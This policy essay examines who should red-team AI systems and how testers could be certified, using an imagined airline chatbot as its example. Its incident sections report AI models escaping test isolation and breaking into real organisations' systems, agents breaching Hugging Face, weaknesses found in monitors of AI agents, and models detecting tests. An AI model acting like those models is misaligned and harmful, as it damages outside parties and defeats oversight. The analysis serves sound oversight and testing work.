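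METR avoids part of this problem. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. It is funded by donations, and reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It still depends on developers for access, without which it could not do much of its work. For ordinary products such as the airline's chatbot, a regulator could collect a levy from all airlines and use it to pay testing firms that the regulator chooses, so the firms would have little reason to please any one airline.

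Secrecy can mislead the public even when every tester is honest. Suppose ten airlines commission tests of their chatbots under contracts that let the client block publication. Four tests find serious leaks, and those four airlines keep the reports private. Passengers see six clean reports, all of them accurate, and conclude that airline chatbots are safe. NTIA raises the same worry about confidentiality agreements for red teams. A public register could help if airlines had to enter each test before it began, because anyone could then see that four reports were missing.

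Deadlines matter because faults take time to find. If a team needs five working days on average to find a fault, and has the same chance of finding it at any moment of the search, it has about a 33% chance of finding it within two days, 70% within six and 95% within fifteen. A two-day test will therefore probably produce a clean report despite the fault.

Real evaluators have worked to such deadlines. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 model than with earlier ones, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. They started with two days on OpenAI's premises and ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't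 look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the point about AI agents comes from the researchers' own report.

### What became of the DEF CON results

The best-known public exercise took place at DEF CON in Las Vegas in August 2023. The organisers counted 2,244 participants, who held more than 17,000 conversations with eight language models. NTIA says the White House got involved in red teaming partly to increase the number and variety of red teamers.

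If every participant had used one full 50-minute turn, they would have tested for about 1,870 hours in total, nearly four times as long as the airline's six testers would work in two weeks. But a visitor with a promising lead had to stop when the time ran out, whereas a professional could return to it the next morning. The event was therefore better suited to finding many faults that can be found quickly than a few that need longer investigation.

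Publishing the conversations helped researchers but did not require any developer to fix anything. A public exercise for airline chatbots would therefore need something more, such as a promise from each airline to respond to every confirmed finding by a fixed date.

### A safe harbour for people without an invitation

The visitors to DEF CON had permission to attack the models, but a doctoral student who tries the same attacks at home may be breaking the developer's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms prohibit independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

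They report that some researchers study milder problems because they are less likely to lose their accounts that way. Others share a discovery only with close contacts, so most of the people who could check it don't know about it. Companies run access programmes, but applicants who know somebody inside seem to do better. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers reporting it and their colleagues, so it shows that the problems exist but not how common they are.

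Longpre and colleagues ask developers for two commitments. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend their accounts for this testing. The technical safe harbour is necessary because an automated filter can close an account long before a lawyer looks at the case.

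A fraudster caught stealing vouchers could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities or non-profits decide who gets a protected account, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Prior approval would stop most fraudsters, but it could also exclude the passenger who finds a leak by accident. An appeal based on conduct would treat her better because, unlike the fraudster, she reported the leak promptly and took nothing.

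A safe harbour protects the person who finds a flaw but does not ensure that everyone who needs to know about it is told. Suppose 30 airlines rent the same model and a student tells one of them about the supervisor trick. That airline rewrites its instructions, but the other 29 keep losing vouchers. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group of researchers, proposes standard flaw reports, developer-run disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a coordination centre to pass each report to every company it affects.

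Since then, the largest developers have mostly widened access for evaluators they choose themselves. OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is reasonable if it has an end date. But the student has no contract with OpenAI, so she cannot tell from its principles for assessors whether she will keep her account.

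### When the test itself is a crime

Violating a company's terms is usually a civil matter, but breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in many countries. In 2022 the US Department of Justice issued guidance that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability", which fits trying to get flight numbers out of a booking system. Testing for invented refund rules or racist replies fits less well, so Longpre and colleagues extend the definition to safety research in general. The guidance binds only prosecutors, so the company can still sue.

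Testing whether an image generator will produce sexual images of children is harder, because in the UK making such an image is an offence even if the purpose is to check a safeguard. If a tester asks for one and the safeguard fails, the tester has committed the offence.

In November 2025 the UK government proposed an exception in an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. It would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce this material. The government also said it would bring in experts to work out how to test securely and protect the testers. The exception would not cover ordinary red-teaming firms or independent researchers. The announcement did not itself permit any testing, and even a well-known charity could start only after the provision was in force and ministers had authorised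 it.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Testing can also harm people who have no connection to the AI system being tested. In late July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the open internet during security tests that should have been isolated from it, and had entered the systems of three real organisations. Meta and Google disclosed cases of their own that year, both involving an outside testing firm.

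On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two further incidents. In one, a testing firm called Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The invented target shared its name with a real website, and a model mistook the website for part of the exercise and broke into it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the evaluations and added safeguards, and the affected parties were informed. Irregular had found no damage beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way. It had also reported related incidents at other developers from the same test environment.

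In the second incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had given models internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would. It had told them which systems were out of bounds, but not how they were allowed to use the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. Security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

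A government body and a specialist firm both made mistakes within the same few weeks, so independence doesn't guarantee that a tester will be careful. Testers can also be attacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky evaluations, agrees their scope, approves internet access and handles incidents, and Irregular began writing a paper on containment. These are sensible steps, but they leave each developer to write its own rules. The incidents suggest duties that a law or a standard could place on every tester:

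- **Isolation.** Before the model arrives, somebody tries to reach the outside world from inside the test environment. The airline's testers would check that the copied booking system cannot send email, since an invented passenger's address might belong to a real person.
- **Authorisation.** The scope names the permitted targets and says what the model may do with each tool, including the internet. Testers check that no invented name belongs to a real organisation.
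- **Incident reporting.** The tester informs the victim, the developer and anyone else who uses the same environment, within a fixed time. Six days passed between the institute's discovery and its message to OpenAI.
- **Liability.** Whoever controls the environment compensates the victim first and carries insurance for it, then recovers the money from others who were at fault.

The duty on liability is the most debatable. A developer that switches off a model's safeguards for a test may know far more about what the model could do than the testing firm does, and a small firm may be unable to afford the insurance. But the owner of the website in Irregular's test had no contract with anyone involved, and it would be unfair to make the owner work out whose mistake it was. For the same reason, a safe harbour should protect a tester from the developer whose system is under test, but not from strangers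 the test harms.

Courts may settle some questions about who should test AI, and on what terms, before legislatures do. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Evaluators inside the developers

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Such evaluators could watch a model during training and ask why the company made a decision, which people who test only the finished product cannot do. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

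The negotiations were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies, fearing for their trade secrets, had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic then settled on three levels of access and reserves the highest for METR. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

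| Evaluator and developer | What the evaluator can see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six employees have offices, equipment and internal access much like the company's own risk teams | No customer data or model architecture; Anthropic can redact but cannot veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
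| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, including at least one unreleased, and selected internal tests, for six weeks | OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions; no published results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour, for four months | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to |

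Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for this work and that the two companies have run a joint business since December 2025. Accenture may well satisfy Anthropic's rule, since it is big enough to survive the loss of one client. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, and Accenture would not meet that standard.

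METR's first major assessment under the new terms examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep useful information from other AI developers. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning and have to trust METR's judgment.

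OpenAI named its four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which of its requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Those terms are better than many hired firms get. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) fairly concludes that the programme is welcome and the assessors are credible, but that it does not fulfil the pledge.

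Assessors' access to staff is a particular weakness. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), reposted by HeadTopics, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

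Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the case may make other employees hesitate to tell assessors which safeguards worry them.

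### Whether independence improves the findings

Outsiders have found problems in AI companies' safety work. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported a similar result at OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR (2026) also concluded in May that a section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

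None of this shows whether the testers found the vulnerabilities because they were independent or because they had time and a fresh perspective. An Anthropic employee from another department, with three free weeks and the same brief, might have found the same vulnerabilities.

A fair trial would give three equally skilled teams the same access to the same system for three weeks. The first would be the developer's own staff from outside the project. The developer would pay the second and could hire it again, while a regulator would choose and pay the third. The organisers would plant ten faults beforehand, some serious enough to delay a launch, and afterwards compare each team's logs with its final report. They would have to repeat the trial on many systems, because a team might do well on one by luck.

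If the second team logged as many faults as the regulator's team but left some out of its reports or graded them lower, payment would be distorting what the team reported, not how it searched. The regulator could then let airlines choose their own testers, provided it received the logs. If the regulator's team found more faults than the second team, access to the logs would not be enough, and the regulator would have reason to choose the testers itself. If the developer's own staff did as well as either of the other teams, an airline could meet the requirement for a second team with six employees from another department.

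## Who should certify the quality of red teams

Somebody has to judge how well a red team can attack a chatbot, whether the airline uses six employees from another department or a firm that the regulator chose. The regulator could interview every team before every test, but it would need a large staff to do this for 30 airlines that update their chatbots several times a year. Accepting a certificate would be easier, as long as it covers the right thing.

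### What a certificate can cover

Even if the airline's website displays four accurate certificates from respectable bodies, its chatbot could still give a stalker a flight number.

| Certificate for | What the assessor checked | How the flight number could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | One version of the product, against set tests | The supplier updates the model a week later |
| The airline's management process | Policies, responsibilities and records | The airline follows its process and accepts a weak test |
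| The testing firm | Its procedures, insurance and past work | The firm sends its two least experienced people |
| The individual tester | Her knowledge and skill | The airline gives her one afternoon and no access to the booking tool |

The British Standards Institution (BSI), which helps to write standards and also sells assessments, launched three schemes for AI on 14 October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes what each one covers:

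- **High-risk biometric systems**, such as those that identify people at a distance. BSI reviews the company's documents and quality management against the EU AI Act. It is not yet a "notified body", an organisation with the official status to issue certificates under the Act, so for now it can only help companies prepare.
- **Applications built on language models.** BSI tests the finished product, including the company's own data, instructions and safeguards. It can measure whether answers are correct, relevant and free of toxic content.
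- **Risk management for a single product.** BSI assesses how well a company identifies and controls the product's risks. A successful company receives a certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust.

BSI's test of language-model applications measures whether answers are correct, so it could catch an invented refund rule. But Biometric Update does not list resistance to attack among the things the test measures, and none of the three schemes assesses red teams.

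Certificates for management processes have the most complete system of checks. A certifier examines a company against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. The certifier has to meet its own standard, ISO/IEC 42006. NTIA described that standard in 2024, when it was still a draft, as covering the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. A national accreditation body in turn checks the certifier. In the UK this is UKAS, which has been developing accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers. The company, the certifier and UKAS could all do their jobs properly without anyone testing an AI system with hostile prompts.

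A certificate of security would need a standard with firm requirements. The European standard EN 304 223 has some, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes that ETSI was still developing a companion document on how to assess conformity with it. That certificate would also cover the AI system, not the red team that attacked it.

### How the EU checks the testers of banks

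Financial supervisors already deal with a similar problem. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the firm and attack its live systems. Authorities select firms based on their size, their importance to the financial system and the risks to their technology.

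The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. A bank first forms a small control team, and almost no other employees know about the test. The bank proposes which functions to attack, and the authority approves the scope. An outside firm then studies who might attack the bank and how, and the control team picks at least three scenarios. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks, trying to reach agreed targets called "flags". If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can test the next line of defence.

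Afterwards, the testers and the bank's defenders replay the attack together. The bank has to write a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed fix and the staff responsible for it.

The Commission sets requirements for the people who will do the work, as well as for their employer. A team of external testers needs:

- a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two testers with two years each;
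- at least five references from earlier work, and a combined record of at least five assignments;
- knowledge of the bank's business, and skills that range from writing attack software to deceiving staff;
- insurance against misconduct and negligence.

Under DORA, testers must also be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. External testers must supply copies of suitable professional certificates, among other evidence. The bank shows all the evidence to the authority before signing a contract, and cannot hire the testers if the authority finds that they do not meet the requirements.

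A bank may use its own employees as testers if the authority approves. They must have worked for the bank, or for a technology company in its group, for the previous 12 months. Outsiders must still do the study of likely attackers. The bank must hire external testers for every third test, and a team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as internal. Banks that the EU classes as significant must always use external testers.

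At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the test met the requirements, so that authorities in other EU countries can accept the test. The attestation does not mean that the bank is secure, since a bank can receive one even if the testers reached every flag, as long as it ran the test properly and produced a repair plan.

These rules apply only to the most demanding tests. Most financial firms must also arrange ordinary security tests every year, and they choose the independent testers themselves. FMA's *DORA*, the Austrian financial supervisor's guidance, explains that Austria has no special accreditation for these testers.

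### What would work for AI

An aviation regulator could copy the check on named testers. The airline would send it the records of the six people who would attack the chatbot, and the regulator could reject them before the airline signed a contract. This would stop a firm from winning the work with its best people and then sending its juniors. The regulator could also copy the limited attestation, because it is easier to confirm that a test followed the rules than that a chatbot is safe.

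In some cases, DORA allows several financial firms that rely on the same technology company to take part in one pooled test of it. Similarly, 30 airlines that rent the same language model could share the cost of one thorough test of the model, and each could then test its own vouchers and booking tools. Together, they might be able to afford a very good team that would be too expensive for one airline.

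The experience requirement would be harder to copy. Someone who began attacking chatbots when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 would not have five years' experience until November 2027. A regulator that insisted on five years would mostly get people from computer security, who may be very good at breaking into a booking server but have little practice at getting a chatbot to break its rules. The regulator could ask for less experience or accept relevant work from other fields. For the voucher test, a former fraud investigator might be a better choice than someone with ten years' experience in network security.

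The timetable is also too slow. A bank has up to six months to submit its scope, and the study of attackers typically takes about four weeks. The minimum 12 weeks of attacks, up to ten weeks for reports and the replay, and up to eight for the repair plan can bring the total to about 14 months. By then, the airline's supplier might have replaced its model several times. The three-year interval between tests makes the problem worse. The regulator would do better to require shorter tests after major updates and a long one less often.

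Flags work well for some chatbot failures, such as revealing an invented passenger's flight number, because the testers either obtain the number or they don't. For vaguer failures, such as a reply that a refund is "very likely", an authority would need to approve the rules for judging them as well as the targets.

Banks keep these tests secret because staff who know about one are likely to be more alert than usual, which changes the result. A model that detects a test creates the same problem. The bank can solve it by telling very few people, but the airline would need a test environment that the chatbot could not distinguish from real use. Attacking the live chatbot would be more realistic still, but it could put real passengers at risk, and the incidents of summer 2026 showed how easily AI tests can affect outsiders.

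### Who could do the certifying

A professional body, a commercial certifier, a state agency or a government institute could certify red teams. A good certifier would know how to attack AI systems, have no stake in who passes, keep up with new attacks and answer to someone for its mistakes.

CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, already accredits penetration testers. On 28 July 2026 it added an optional module on AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* explains that the module is for firms that *use* AI in penetration tests and want to show that they do so responsibly. A firm might qualify by properly managing the AI program that scans the airline's booking server, without showing that anyone at the firm can get a chatbot to reveal a flight number.

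The module does show how quickly a professional body can act. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CREST had accredited ten companies by 3 September. CREST can also discipline accredited firms through its existing complaints process, which an airline could use if it received careless work. But CREST's members sell the services it accredits, and an industry body may hesitate to set an exam that many of its members would fail.

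Commercial certifiers such as BSI have long experience of checking companies against written criteria. They are less well placed to judge a red team, whose best work may be an attack that no criterion mentions. BSI competes with DEKRA, SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, which all offer assessments or related services for AI. This competition should keep prices down, but it also means that a testing firm that expects to fail with a strict certifier can look for a more lenient one.

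A state could keep a register instead. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. This would make auditors easier to hold to account, but enrolment would not test their competence, so a poor auditor could enrol as easily as a good one. SB 813, another California bill, proposed in an early version that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the least demanding body. If the certifier made a mistake, an injured person might be left without compensation.

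Government institutes probably know most about attacking the most capable models. But the UK's AI Security Institute concentrates on security risks from advanced AI, and would probably not want to examine people who test airline chatbots. Its American counterpart has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers, which give it no authority over testing firms. Either institute could help to write a difficult exam, but its own testers should also have to pass an exam, since the UK institute was involved in one of the 2026 incidents.

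| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional body, such as CREST | Strong in computer security; attacking chatbots is partly a different skill | Its members sell what it accredits | High | Complaints and discipline |
| Commercial certifier, such as BSI | Strong at checking against written criteria | Its clients pay it and can leave | Moderate, once a standard exists | An accreditation body can check its work |
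| State agency | It would have to hire experts | No clients to please | Low, if it needs a new law | Courts and legislators |
| Government institute | Strong on grave dangers | No commercial tie, but it works with developers | High for new tests, with limited staff | Ministers |

No single body is strong on every criterion, so it would make sense to divide the work. An institute could write the certification exam and update it as attacks change. A professional body could run the exam and handle complaints, while an accreditation body checked that it marked everyone fairly. The regulator would keep the power to reject a team for a particular test, as financial authorities do. This would mean paying and coordinating more people, but the body that earns money when candidates pass would not also decide how hard the exam is.

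### The UK's plan for a profession

The UK government has considered a broader version of this question. It wants to improve "AI assurance", its term for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy, which includes audits and many kinds of test. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024 and valued the market at about £1 billion. But DSIT admits in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) that the quality of what these companies sell is unclear. Individuals can earn some certificates, but the quality of these is hard to determine, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them.

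DSIT compared three ways to raise quality and judged certifying or registering individuals the best for the near term, because assurance firms could then show customers that they employ qualified people. It wants to prepare this carefully, and thinks that setting up a regulated industry body straight away may be premature because there is no agreement yet on which skills the work needs. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train their AI auditors themselves and that newcomers have no clear route into the job.

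Another option was to certify the processes that assurance firms use, such as risk assessments or bias audits, which would help customers know what to expect. DSIT worries about the cost and delay, and cites the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes six months to a year on average. A certificate might also imply that experts agree on the best method when they don't, and make it harder for a firm to change its method later, an objection that is especially strong for red teaming.

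The remaining option was for UKAS to accredit assurance firms. DSIT likes the international recognition this would bring, but finds that too few standards exist for accreditation to have much effect soon. DSIT left certification of AI products out of the roadmap.

*Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the UK accountancy body ICAEW, suggests that ISAE 3000, an existing general standard for assurance work, could help certify red teams. It also notes that people disagree about whether the standard is enough. An accountant who followed it could check that evidence supported the airline's report on its red teaming, but would need someone else to judge whether the attacks were any good.

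The government has since begun to carry out the plan. In January 2026 it announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that the centre has £10.5 million in government funding and will help develop tools for assessing AI.

In June the government launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT. Its members include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* says the group will initially meet for one year. The group will write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills that assurance work requires and map the information that assessors need from their clients. These are typical steps in forming a profession. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?*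 (2025) associates that process with training or certification, codes of conduct, membership bodies and standard practices.

The result may not help the airline to choose a red team. The technology trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, expects professional certification to start with AI auditing, because that is the most mature part of the market (*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). An auditor may be able to find a trick that the criteria missed, as a red teamer must, but an exam for auditors would mostly test whether they know the criteria and can recognise good evidence. techUK also acknowledged in June that the field had no agreed description of skills and no professional body. By December, its *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described delivery of the roadmap as "well underway".

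### Who may audit under the White House accord

In the United States, large AI companies have promised outside assessment before anyone has settled who is qualified to provide it. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to check that they work. An independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the findings and the company's response.

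Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, the assessment firm that certified Anthropic's management of its AI work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what makes assessors independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her example is a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then reports favourably on them.

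She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business relationships and independent reviews of assessors' work. She also thinks accreditation can help "where appropriate". Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules would probably bring it customers and keep some competitors out. Her interest is a reason to be careful about her proposals, especially if the required qualifications match those that firms like hers already have, but it does not mean she is wrong about the gap.

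Desai also recognises that technical testers and assurance professionals have different expertise, and that neither kind qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. Under the accord, a developer could hire an excellent accounting firm that has never attacked a model, or an excellent red team that has never examined how a board makes decisions, and each would miss some problems that the other would find.

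The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 leave a similar gap, because a firm with no financial ties to a developer can still be bad at auditing.

### Three objections to certification

A certifier may become too friendly with the firms that pay it, a problem known as capture. Suppose it earns €10,000 a year from each red-teaming firm it certifies. If it fails a firm for careless work, it loses that fee, and a rival certifier may accept the firm the following month. Certification would then have moved the conflict of interest from the testers to the certifier.

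Rules can reduce the problem. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an auditor's independence partly depends on what other services it sold to the same company in the previous 12 months. A similar rule would stop a firm from designing the airline's safeguards in March and judging them in September. ForHumanity, a charity that provides AI audit services, told NTIA that auditors should be liable for false assurance of compliance. If a certifier had to compensate people harmed by work it had approved without a proper check, passing a weak firm could cost it far more than €10,000.

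Adding another body to check the certifier raises the same question about that body, so at some point people outside the system have to be able to see the evidence. NTIA suggests that openness about methods and goals may be the most important check on quality, with or without certificates. A certifier could publish its pass rate, old exam questions and the complaints it upheld, so that researchers and journalists could judge whether it was strict.

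Requiring certification could leave too few red teams to meet demand. If 30 airlines each needed a certified team once a year, and the country had three such teams that could each do eight tests, six airlines would go without and the others would pay more. Databricks, a software company, argued in a comment to NTIA that the market was not mature enough to support compulsory outside audits. NTIA also warns that strict credentials could artificially limit the supply of evaluators. They could also exclude the outsiders who make red teaming useful, such as a passenger who has never taken a security exam but notices curt answers to people with foreign-sounding names.

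The Commission's rules on banks allow for shortages of qualified testers. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who lack some of the usual qualifications if it takes measures against the added risk and records those measures. An aviation regulator could do the same, for instance by letting an uncertified team work under a certified leader. This is a good answer while experts are scarce, but the exception would need an end date, or airlines might get used to it. The regulator could instead require the certificate only of the team leader from the start, which would leave room for passengers, fraud investigators and students.

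People may trust a certificate more than they should. In research that BSI cites, 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. BSI sells such validation, so it has an interest in the figure. If the figure is accurate, it also suggests that a bad certificate could do a lot of harm. A passenger who sees "tested by a certified red team" on an airline's chatbot may assume that the chatbot is safe, even if the team found ten faults that the airline never repaired.

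A product's certificate would be more useful if it named the version tested and the serious faults that remain, and it could expire when the product changes. Desai describes a joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, which assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly testing suits a product that changes every month much better than an annual certificate does, although an agent could still become vulnerable the day after a test. A red team's certificate should lapse after a year or so, because a team that was good at last year's attacks may not know the newer ones.

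### Testing the testers with planted flaws

References and years of experience are indirect evidence of skill. A certifier could measure skill more directly by planting faults in a chatbot and counting how many each team finds. One fault might make the chatbot obey commands in email attachments. Another might make it reveal a flight number, but only when a customer writes in Portuguese and mentions a connecting flight.

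The number of faults matters a great deal to a certifier who wants to pass a strong team and fail a weak one. Suppose the strong team has an 80% chance of finding each fault, the weak team has a 50% chance, and finding one fault does not affect the chance of finding another.

| Planted faults | Pass mark | Chance that the weak team passes | Chance that the strong team fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | About 17% | About 12% |
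| 40 | 27 | About 2% | About 2% |

With a ten-fault exam, the certifier would therefore pass about one weak team in six and fail about one strong team in eight. With 40 faults, both errors become rare. The examiners would have to spread the faults over several chatbots, because a single chatbot with 40 holes would be too easy to attack and nothing like a real product. Real faults are often related, so a team that finds one way to hide a command may quickly find three more. The certifier would need even more faults to be equally sure.

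Finding most of the planted faults should not be enough to pass, because a team could do so by chance if it reported hundreds of harmless replies as failures. The examiners should therefore deduct marks for false alarms. They should also check that the team grades a leaked flight number as more serious than a lost voucher, and describes each attack clearly enough for someone else to repeat it. The test environment could contain an address that appears to lead to a real company outside the agreed scope. A team whose software attacked that address would fail, however many faults the team had found.

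The exam would need new faults every time, or firms would train their staff on the old ones. Faults that examiners invent may also differ from those that appear by accident, and a team could be good at finding one kind but not the other. The certifier could therefore include faults from real products that the owners had fixed without publishing the details. It could also ask teams to attack a chatbot with no planted faults and judge any new weaknesses they found, which would reward originality that a test with a fixed list of faults cannot measure.

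Finally, the certifier would have to check that its exam predicts good work on real systems. A regulator could randomly assign certified and uncertified teams to test the chatbots of comparable airlines, with the same time and access, and have a separate panel confirm the faults each team reported. It could then follow the chatbots for a year and count the serious faults each team had missed. If the certified teams did no better, the regulator would have no good reason to require the certificate.
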